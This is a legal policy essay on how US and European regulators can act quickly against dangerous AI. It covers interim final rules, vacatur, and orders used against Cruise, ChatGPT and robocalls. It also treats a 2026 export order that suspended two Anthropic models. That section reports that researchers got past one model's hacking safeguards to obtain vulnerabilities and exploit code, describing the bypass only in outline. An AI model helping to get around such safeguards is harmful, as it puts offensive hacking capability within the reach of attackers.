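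That footnote matters a great deal in suits against rules because vacating a rule has the same practical effect as a nationwide injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Court's Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* (2025). Within a week of *CASA*, two federal judges in Washington had held that they could still vacate unlawful agency actions, according to Crowell & Moring's *APA Relief May Blunt Justices Universal Injunction Ruling*. The firm's later alert, *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief Available Under the APA* (2026), reports a similar ruling that also covers stays. In June 2026 a judge vacated most of a federal rule on enrolment in Obamacare health plans (Parduhn, 2026, *Judge vacates most of controversial 2025 ACA enrollment, eligibility rule*). *CASA* has therefore changed little so far for people who challenge agency rules.

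The Supreme Court could change that. The APA says courts shall "set aside" unlawful agency action, and the justices disagree about what this means. Chief Justice Roberts has remarked that D.C. Circuit judges vacate agency actions "five times before breakfast". Justice Kavanaugh argues that Congress gave courts the power to act against the rule itself, a view discussed in another post on Notice & Comment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*, Justice Gorsuch finds it odd that Congress would put such a sweeping remedy in this section of the APA when a different section deals with remedies.

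On 14 October 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA authorises universal vacatur and, if so, when. Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the Court's cases, used a statistical model to estimate a 76 percent chance that the justices would hear the case (*Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association*, 2026).

If the government won outright, the agency could still enforce a rule against everyone who hadn't sued, even after a court found the rule unlawful. This would be a serious loss for the thousands of businesses that might fall under a rule on *using* AI. It would matter less for a rule on the few companies that build the most advanced models, since each can afford its own lawyers.

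### How long challenged rules stay in force

The case that the government took to the Supreme Court shows how long an interim final rule can last. The No Surprises Act protects patients from unexpected bills by doctors outside their insurance network. The insurer and the doctor settle the payment between themselves, and the median rate in the insurer's contracts is an important benchmark. On 13 July 2021 three federal departments issued an interim final rule that required insurers to include every contract rate when calculating the median, even rates for services that the contracted doctor never performs. Doctors have no reason to negotiate these "ghost rates", so some were as low as $0, which lowered the benchmark.

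The Texas Medical Association, which represents doctors, and other plaintiffs sued. On 24 August 2023, a little over two years after the rule came out, a district court vacated parts of it, according to the *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). A three-judge appeals panel reversed that decision in 2024, and the full Fifth Circuit then reheard the case. On 11 August 2026, the full court upheld the vacatur of two provisions, including the one on ghost rates, and reversed it for a third, according to Mealey's *En Banc 5th Circuit Nixes Part Of Agencies' No Surprises Act Rule* (2026).

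Even after the district court's ruling in 2023, the departments kept promising not to penalise insurers that used the old method, most recently for services before 1 October 2026 (HHS, *Defendants Response to Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2026). Insurers could therefore keep using it for more than five years after the departments published the rule. The doctors argued that the latest extension showed vacatur wasn't causing undue disruption. That may be true, but perhaps only because the departments weren't making insurers follow the ruling.

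The challengers in the Fifth Circuit's *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026) won because the rule contradicted the statute, not because the departments lacked good cause to skip public comment. But skipping it still hurt the departments. They argued that it was impractical to work out which services a doctor really provides, and the judges replied that they could have found out by taking comments. The court found it "awkward, to say the least" for the departments to complain of having too little information from doctors. An AI regulator that skipped comment and later claimed not to know how developers work would invite the same reply.

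The sex-offender rule also lasted a long time. The Attorney General issued it on 28 February 2007, and for 17 months it was the only basis for applying the registration law to older convictions, until guidelines that had gone through public comment took effect on 1 August 2008. Courts were still ruling on convictions from this period in 2014.

### Repairing a rule with late comments

An agency that fears a court will reject its good-cause claim can take comments on its interim rule, answer them, and issue a final rule in its place. Before 2020, courts disagreed about whether this corrected the original mistake. Some gave late comments no weight. In one of the cases about the EPA's 1978 list, the Fifth Circuit warned that an agency could otherwise skip comment whenever it liked and "republish the regulation before a reviewing court could act". Other courts treated the final rule as ending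 the dispute. The D.C. Circuit upheld the final rule only if the agency had kept an open mind about the comments.

The Supreme Court largely settled this in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). Federal rules required most employers' health plans to cover contraception. In 2017 the departments in charge issued interim final rules that let many more employers opt out for religious or moral reasons. They took comments and issued nearly identical final rules in 2018. Pennsylvania and New Jersey sued, and the Third Circuit ruled for them, partly because the departments hadn't shown "real open-mindedness" towards the comments.

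The Supreme Court reversed in three steps:

1. The departments had called their document "Interim Final Rules with Request for Comments" instead of a "General Notice of Proposed Rulemaking". The Court held that the name didn't make the procedure defective, as a summary by the Federalist Society explains. The document told people what the departments were doing and asked for their views, which is what a proposal does. If using the wrong title broke the APA at all, the error was harmless.
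2. The Court rejected the open mind test because it had "no basis in the APA".
3. It applied what it called the APA's "objective criteria" instead. The Harvard Law Review's *Health Care Law* lists them: the agency must give notice and a chance to comment, state the rule's basis and purpose, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The departments had done all of this, so the final rules were procedurally valid.

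An agency can therefore protect its final rule from most procedural challenges by following those steps, even if the final rule is almost identical to the interim one. Once the final rule replaces the interim rule, a lawsuit about the interim rule can also become moot, meaning the court dismisses it because there is nothing left to decide. In 2019 the First Circuit dismissed objections to interim rules as moot because the rules no longer existed.

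This gives agencies a strong reason to move quickly. The final rule on truck licences came out 137 days after the interim one. That was too late to prevent a stay, but the airports and the doctors waited two years for their first decisions on the merits. An AI regulator that matched that 137-day pace would have a good chance of replacing its interim rule before any court reached a final decision on good cause.

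In *Little Sisters*, the Court didn't decide whether the departments had good cause for the interim rules, so an interim rule remains vulnerable until the agency replaces it. It is also unclear whether an agency could skip advance comment with no plausible excuse, knowing that it could correct the defect later. The Court's reasoning seems to allow this for the final rule, which is a little alarming, because the good cause requirement would then matter only during the months before the replacement.

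Replacing an interim rule also doesn't undo its earlier effects. Courts kept hearing cases about the 2007 sex-offender rule because the defendants' convictions depended on it. Likewise, an AI company fined for breaking an interim rule could presumably still argue that the rule was invalid at the time, even if an identical final rule had since taken effect. A court can also strike down the final rule for other common reasons, such as a lack of statutory authority or poor reasoning.

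### Do late comments change anything?

Hickman and Thomson argue that agencies are less likely to listen once a rule is in force, partly because people who have committed to a choice tend to look for evidence that they were right. The public may also see less point in writing to an agency that has already decided. A Treasury official told them that the department puts much more effort into temporary tax regulations than into proposed ones, because the temporary ones are binding. Hickman and Thomson take this as a sign of how committed an agency is by the time it asks for comments. The Third Circuit similarly said in 1979 that a challenger at that stage "must come hat-in-hand".

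Hickman and Thomson propose that courts presume a rule invalid if the agency took comments only after issuing it. The agency could still save the rule by showing how it responded to those late comments and why it didn't take comments first. If courts ignored late comments altogether, thousands of existing rules would be in doubt, and agencies that got no credit for taking late comments might stop asking for any. After *Little Sisters*, lower courts have little room to apply such a presumption. In a 2023 article, Hickman and Thomson criticised the Supreme Court's reasoning in that case.

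Agencies change interim rules fairly often. In GAO's 2012 study, agencies revised 31 of the 51 major rules they followed up on, so late comments can clearly make a difference. But GAO didn't compare this with how often agencies revise ordinary proposals, and the figure includes both small and large changes.

Individual cases suggest that agencies correct details and keep their main decision. The EPA reaffirmed many but not all of its 1978 classifications after six months. The truck licence rule survived with minor changes, even though two judges had found it probably unlawful. After learning that some contracts listed $0 rates, the departments behind the No Surprises Act rule told insurers to leave those out, but they kept counting rates of $1.

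Advance comment doesn't guarantee much more. The TSA heard from 170 airport operators before it finalised its rule and still changed little. An agency that has made up its mind can ignore comments at any stage, though Hickman and Thomson are probably right that timing matters. For an emergency AI rule, correcting details would still be very useful. The most likely mistake in a hurried rule is a definition that covers harmless products, and developers can point that out without persuading the agency to abandon the rule.

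### Recommendation 2024-6 and the argument over expiry dates

The most detailed official advice on interim final rules comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body for which Squillace wrote his study. *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (Recommendation 2024-6), adopted in December 2024, encourages agencies to use interim final rules when advance comment would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. Agencies should give people at least 30 days to comment, and in most cases at least 60 for a major rule. They should also accept comments on whether they had good cause. Afterwards they should publish a new final rule "as expeditiously as possible", starting with major rules, answer all significant comments, and confirm, change or withdraw the interim rule.

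ACUS also suggests ways to hear from people outside the formal comment period. Before deciding whether to claim good cause, an agency can talk to selected groups, hold listening sessions or publish a request for information. Once an interim rule is out, the agency should disclose any private conversations about it, as it would with an ordinary proposal. Alex Goodenough, who represented the White House budget office (OMB) at ACUS, doubted that an agency would usually have time for early outreach in an emergency. ACUS kept the advice but limited it to cases where outreach is "appropriate". In an AI incident, officials could often spend a few days on calls with developers and outside researchers, since they would need that help to understand the problem anyway.

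The main disagreement was about expiry dates. An October 2024 draft raised the idea of an executive order that would give every interim final rule an expiry date. The law professor Michael Herz asked why ACUS didn't recommend this to agencies directly if it was a good idea (Herz, 2024, *Comment from Senior Fellow Michael E. Herz on Public Engagement in Agency*). OMB wanted no fixed date. In a comment on the November draft, Alex Goodenough called one year "far too short" and suggested a non-binding recommendation of at least three (Goodenough, 2024, *Comment from Government Member Alex Goodenough on Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking*). Congress already makes temporary tax regulations expire after three years. Goodenough also pointed out that emergency rules come in bursts after events such as a terrorist attack or a financial crisis, so an agency could face many deadlines at once while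 still dealing with the emergency.

The final recommendation mostly follows what OMB wanted. It says an agency should state an expiry date "if applicable", but nothing requires the agency to choose one. GAO's August 2026 study found no final version for 64 of 116 major interim rules, so merely asking agencies to hurry seems unlikely to change much.

A useful rule with a fixed expiry date can lapse before its replacement is ready, as happened to OSHA's emergency standard for health workers. But three years is a long time for an AI rule, because the models it was written for could be obsolete by then. The truck licence rule and the EPA's rule for the Fort Berthold oil wells both had final versions within seven months. A narrow AI rule could probably meet a one-year deadline too, if the agency started work on the replacement as soon as it issued the interim version.

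## Orders and rulings instead of new rules

An agency can often stop a dangerous product without writing a new rule. If a company may be breaking existing law, or holds a permit the agency can withdraw, the agency can issue an order to that company alone. California's vehicle regulator took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT ten days after a data breach. By comparison, among the five emergency rules whose timing GAO and Lin documented, the fastest took 53 days from the first declaration of an emergency.

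### How an order differs from a rule

A rule sets a standard for a whole class of companies, including ones that don't exist yet. In an order, an agency decides how the law applies to a named party or a particular dispute. Under the APA, this is adjudication, which includes licensing decisions as well as accusations of lawbreaking.

An agency making an order doesn't have to publish a proposal, take public comments or show good cause for skipping those steps. It also only has to find out what one company did and whether the law allows it, rather than think about every product a rule might cover. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court largely left agencies free to choose between rules and orders, partly because agencies can't foresee every problem.

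An order needs statutory authority just as a rule does, and it binds only the parties. Competitors may change their conduct in response, but the agency has to bring a separate case against any that don't.

The agency also usually owes the company notice and a hearing. A full hearing resembles a trial and can take years, so an agency that issues a fast order generally has to hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1908, when it let Chicago seize spoiled food before hearing from the owner. Under the APA, a federal agency must normally give a company a written warning and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to withdraw a licence. It can skip both if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

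Regulators used these methods in four cases involving AI:

| Action | What prompted it | Date issued | Days | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary limit on ChatGPT's use of personal data in Italy | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 | OpenAI |
| US ruling on AI-generated voices in phone calls | Fake Biden calls, reported 22 January 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 17 | All callers, through an existing statute |
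| Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in California | Crash, 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 22 | Cruise |
| US order to report crashes of automated vehicles | No single incident | 29 June 2021 | Not applicable | 108 named companies |

### Withdrawing a permit: Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars in the state. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour, according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023).

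Cruise met state officials the next day. The DMV says the company showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for commercial deployment. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, Cruise disputed part of this account, saying it had shared the material proactively and swiftly.

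The DMV could move quickly because it already had regulations for this situation. One requires it to suspend a testing permit immediately if a company's practices make suspension necessary for safety on public roads. Another lets it act if a company misrepresents safety information, as California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains. Officials therefore didn't have to prove the car had broken a detailed technical standard. The crash had happened under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's test cars might respond just as badly.

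The suspension had no end date, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing about its testing permit, but a request wouldn't pause the suspension.

Half of the 22 days passed before the DMV had the complete video. An AI regulator would also depend on a developer's records, so requiring developers to hand over logs promptly might save more time than speeding up the legal procedure.

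The effects went beyond California. Cruise halted its robotaxis across the United States, and in September 2024 the federal road-safety agency fined it $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

An American agency usually has no such permit to suspend for a general-purpose AI model. The closest equivalent is an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs an export licence.

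### A ban before the investigation: ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's regulator, Garante Privacy (the Garante), could restrict ChatGPT's use of personal data even though it had no permit to revoke. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covered ChatGPT, and it lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data.

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT caused a data breach. Italy's regulator, Garante Privacy, opened an inquiry on its own initiative in response to press reports about the breach, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the regulator's president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order.

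Stanzione's reasons in *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* went well beyond the bug. He alleged that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no suitable legal basis for collecting that data to train its models, and didn't check users' ages. He also alleged that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. These would be breaches of existing duties, so the regulator could act without first deciding what the rules for chatbots should be.

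Stanzione acted alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. The order would lapse unless the regulator's board ratified it at a meeting within 30 days, and the board did so on 8 April. An American agency run by several commissioners could use a similar arrangement, which would let one official act immediately but require colleagues to agree soon after.

OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy and offering to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI met the board by video on 5 April. Six days later, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the regulator agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met seven requirements due by 30 April, including giving people a way to object to their data being used for training and asking users to confirm their age. Two further requirements had later deadlines. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation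 of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that the regulator allowed ChatGPT to return after OpenAI had met several conditions. The service came back on 28 April.

The regulator reached its final decision on 2 November 2024, more than 19 months after the emergency order. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the regulator's decision on 18 March 2026.

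The judge ruled only on which country's regulator had the power to decide. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" system, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. The judge found no legal basis for treating those violations separately and held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case to Ireland.

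*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the Irish base existed, in which case nobody could punish that conduct. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with no EU base. If DeepSeek set up a base and had it recognised just before a fine, the court's reasoning would defeat every pending case. This worry seems reasonable, but the judge relied on an opinion from the EU's board of data protection authorities that pending cases move to the new lead authority, which seems to assume that the new authority can finish them.

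OpenAI's lawsuit challenged the 2024 decision, so the court never reviewed the emergency order. The judge also noted that the GDPR lets any national authority concerned adopt provisional measures in urgent cases. Italy could therefore act quickly against an AI company based elsewhere in the EU, but it might have to leave the final penalty to another regulator. The fine was the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Italy's temporary order led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, but the court overturned the later decision even though it followed a full investigation.

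### Applying an old statute: AI voices on the phone

An agency can also announce how existing law applies to a new technology without accusing anyone. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) released a declaratory ruling, an order that resolves uncertainty about what the law means.

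The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Congress didn't define "artificial". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) concluded that the term covers AI-generated voices because no person is speaking the words. The ruling took effect on release.

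The FCC's process took 84 days, although the ruling came only 17 days after the first reports of the New Hampshire calls. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, more than two months before the calls. It said then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the existing restrictions, and it asked for comments. Twenty-six state attorneys general supported that reading, as did telecommunications companies, and no commenter opposed it. The FCC had therefore heard from the public before the scandal made the issue urgent.

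The FCC's ruling interpreted an existing statute rather than creating a new duty. If that interpretation was right, callers had always needed consent to use an AI voice. The FCC had already sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that originated the New Hampshire calls, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024). The FCC (2024) used the ordinary procedure when it considered further requirements for AI-generated calls, publishing a proposal for comment that September.

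The Supreme Court has since weakened rulings like this one. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025) was about unwanted fax advertisements, which the same statute restricts. A medical practice had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, on behalf of everyone who received its faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled in a separate matter that an online fax service wasn't a "telephone facsimile machine". The trial court considered itself bound by that interpretation and ended the class action, which left the practice with a claim over 12 faxes, worth $6,000.

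The Supreme Court reversed this 6–3. It held that a trial court must interpret the statute for itself and give the FCC's view only "appropriate respect". McKesson and the government had argued that an FCC ruling had to be challenged in a federal appeals court, where an affected party has 60 days to sue. The majority thought it would be unfair to bind people who had missed that deadline, since many couldn't have known the ruling would ever affect them.

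The 60-day deadline for challenging the AI-voice ruling passed in April 2024. But a company sued over AI calls can now ask the trial court to reject the FCC's interpretation, whether the plaintiff is the government or a recipient seeking the minimum $500 in damages per call. The company would probably lose, because "artificial" naturally describes a cloned voice and a federal appeals court had already read the word that way in 2023.

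An agency that stretched an old statute further during an AI emergency would be in a weaker position. It could announce its interpretation within days, but companies could ignore it and risk losing in court. *McLaughlin* also creates a risk for companies that rely on a lenient interpretation, as McKesson did.

### An order to a whole industry

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has come closest to using an order in place of a rule. It wanted information on crashes involving driverless cars and advanced driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed while a human supervises. Its existing rules produced only quarterly reports that didn't identify which vehicles had these systems.

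Congress had authorised NHTSA to demand reports "by general or special order". The agency used that power in its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) to require companies to report serious crashes within one day of learning about them, and other crashes of driverless cars every month. It served the order on 108 carmakers, technology companies and others, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order applied to crashes that a company learned about ten or more days after receiving it. Companies that didn't comply risked penalties of up to $22,992 a day for each violation, capped at about $115 million for a related series of violations.

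Federal agencies normally have to seek public comment and White House approval before they collect information from ten or more people or companies. The White House budget office gave NHTSA emergency approval on 30 June 2021, one day after the agency asked (NHTSA, 2021). The approval lasted six months, and NHTSA took public comments when it sought an extension.

Those comments helped expose a problem with the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often didn't follow up on a report for several days. In June 2025 the agency changed the deadline to five days and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. The agency took too long to fix such a simple mistake, at four years,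 but the original order was narrow enough that companies lost only time.

NHTSA originally set the reporting duty to last three years. It has since extended the duty, and in 2026 it asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years. Like many interim final rules, the order has lasted much longer than its form suggests.

An AI agency with the same power could require developers to report dangerous incidents within days. But NHTSA used the order only to collect information. NHTSA would have to use its separate powers over defects and recalls to make a company fix a dangerous car.

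### When many developers share the cause

NHTSA served its order on 108 companies at once, and an agency could easily do the same with the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI models. One could argue that emergency AI rules are therefore unnecessary, and this is mostly right for an incident caused by one company's product. For example, regulators who wanted to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs needed to bind only X and xAI.

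The argument is weaker when many developers share the same problem. Suppose researchers found a way of phrasing requests that made almost every chatbot give working instructions for breaking into a power grid. An agency with the necessary authority could test the leading models and order each developer to block the requests. The agency would still miss any developer it hadn't identified, any model released the following week, and copies of models that people had already downloaded. A rule could cover future developers from the start, though it would also be difficult to enforce against someone running a downloaded copy.

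The agency might also lack evidence against most of the companies. California could suspend Cruise's permits because it had footage of a Cruise car dragging someone, but that footage wasn't evidence that other companies' cars would do the same. If an AI accident came from a training method that many developers used, the agency might have a detailed account of one failure and only a suspicion about the other models. It could justify demanding information from all the developers, but would have more trouble justifying a ban on each product.

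Italy's regulator, Garante Privacy (2026), investigated complaints about deepfakes and found numerous platforms that let people imitate someone else's voice or image. It formally warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app that digitally undresses people. The warning covered more than one company's services, but a warning to users is much weaker than the order that had taken ChatGPT offline in Italy three years earlier.

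Serving identical orders on a whole industry is also legally risky. In the airport case, the D.C. Circuit held that the TSA couldn't avoid public comment by amending the airports' security plans. NHTSA's position is stronger because Congress expressly allowed it to demand reports by general order. An AI agency without similar language in its statute couldn't safely avoid notice and comment just by naming every developer in an order.

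Some proposed laws would let officials order a named developer to shut down a dangerous model, which would give them the authority they need over known companies but not unknown ones. When several developers' models share a danger, an agency would probably do best to issue orders in the first few days to the developers it knows about, then write an interim final rule for everyone else. The orders would limit the immediate harm, and the companies' replies would give the agency better evidence for the rule.

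Successful orders could weaken the agency's claim of good cause, since less danger would remain. The agency would need to show a danger the orders had not removed, such as a smaller developer's model that still gave the instructions.

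## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, and by that night nobody could use them. The department had not written a rule, held a hearing or published any reasons. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court ruled on it.

### From release to shutdown

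Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

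The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic does not mention such a request in its public accounts. The company says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

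Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic staff, unless they were permanent residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company didn't comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times.

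Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script to see when Fable would stop answering, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

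An order about foreigners therefore cut off Americans too, although export law gives the department no power over Americans using an American product in the United States.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The public could not read the letter until the next day, when Bloomberg published it.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A company under an ordinary licensing system would know the answer to the last question before it applied.

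Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick partly relented. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos to "certain trusted partners". The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but it didn't mention Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable.

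On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. By then it had trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. With the filter in place, harmless programming requests are also blocked more often.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

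Lutnick's letter of 12 June didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, so the government's case has to be inferred from officials' later statements. Sacks called the danger grave, saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, according to S&P Global (2026).

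There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on this kind of report. Anthropic agreed that the underlying model was unusually good at hacking, and the safeguards were the main thing keeping those abilities from the public. If someone had found one gap, the government might fear that foreign intelligence services would find a larger one over the weekend.

Anthropic replied that the gap was minor. It said the vulnerabilities were simple and already known, and it found that several less capable models could also identify them. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and nobody had found a "universal" bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thinks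 no developer can currently prevent every bypass. It argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The comparison with other models is Anthropic's strongest point, because foreign users could still get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the government has not published anything that contradicts the results. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implies.

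The lack of reasons also made it hard to rule out retaliation. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military use. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that the Commerce Department was retaliating, but a short public statement of why Fable was different would have let people judge the government's reasoning.

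### How an "is informed" letter works

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's office, uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before a broader public restriction. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions one that the chipmaker Nvidia received in 2025. The June letter was much broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

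Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) send such a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS lists China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, along with a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. It reviews licence applications under this regulation with a "presumption of denial", so Anthropic would have had little reason to expect a licence if it had applied.

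The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed these military-intelligence controls through a fast procedure, an interim final rule titled *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The rule created a power that later let BIS use an even faster procedure.

The regulation fits the June order badly. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported capabilities. But a risk involving a short list of countries doesn't obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer or a British safety researcher.

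The other provision comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Act expressly lets the department impose temporary controls by telling a particular exporter that it needs a licence, which appears to be what Lutnick did. However, this power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, and the text published by FindLaw requires that process to "include a notice and comment period".

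The four House members asked whether the department had followed this process. Kessler told their colleagues in July that the letter hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, because "is informed" letters follow a different procedure from licence applications. That doesn't answer the question, because the statute requires the government to identify the technology before it imposes a control, whatever form the control takes. Unless the government had already done this for AI models like Fable, the second provision gives the order little support.

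### An agency outside most of the APA

An agency regulating AI under most other statutes would have had to defend an order like this under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but Congress exempted export controls from most of its requirements. Under the U.S. Code, the department's work under the 2018 act "shall not be subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706", with two narrow exceptions.

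Section 553 contains the notice-and-comment requirement, and sections 554 to 557 set out how agencies hold formal hearings. Sections 701 to 706 let people challenge agencies in court, including for "arbitrary" decisions. The truck drivers and the airport operators won their cases under these last sections, but a company that receives an "is informed" letter can't easily do the same.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a nearly identical exemption, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) shows that Congress followed it with a clause on public participation "to the extent practicable". The equivalent section of the 2018 act has no such clause. It requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't amend them.

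The exemption removes the APA's comment period but not the one in the export statute. Courts can still generally hear claims that the government violated the Constitution and, in rare cases, that officials went far outside the powers Congress gave them. But a challenger can no longer argue that the agency didn't explain itself, which is usually the easiest argument to make.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

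A company that sends a model's weights to a laboratory in another country is exporting them. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States can also count as an export. Making a foreign engineer at Anthropic able to copy the weights would probably qualify.

An ordinary user types a request, the model runs on a computer that Anthropic controls, and the user gets back text, never the weights. The department treated this as a controlled release, a decision Mayer Brown describes as novel.

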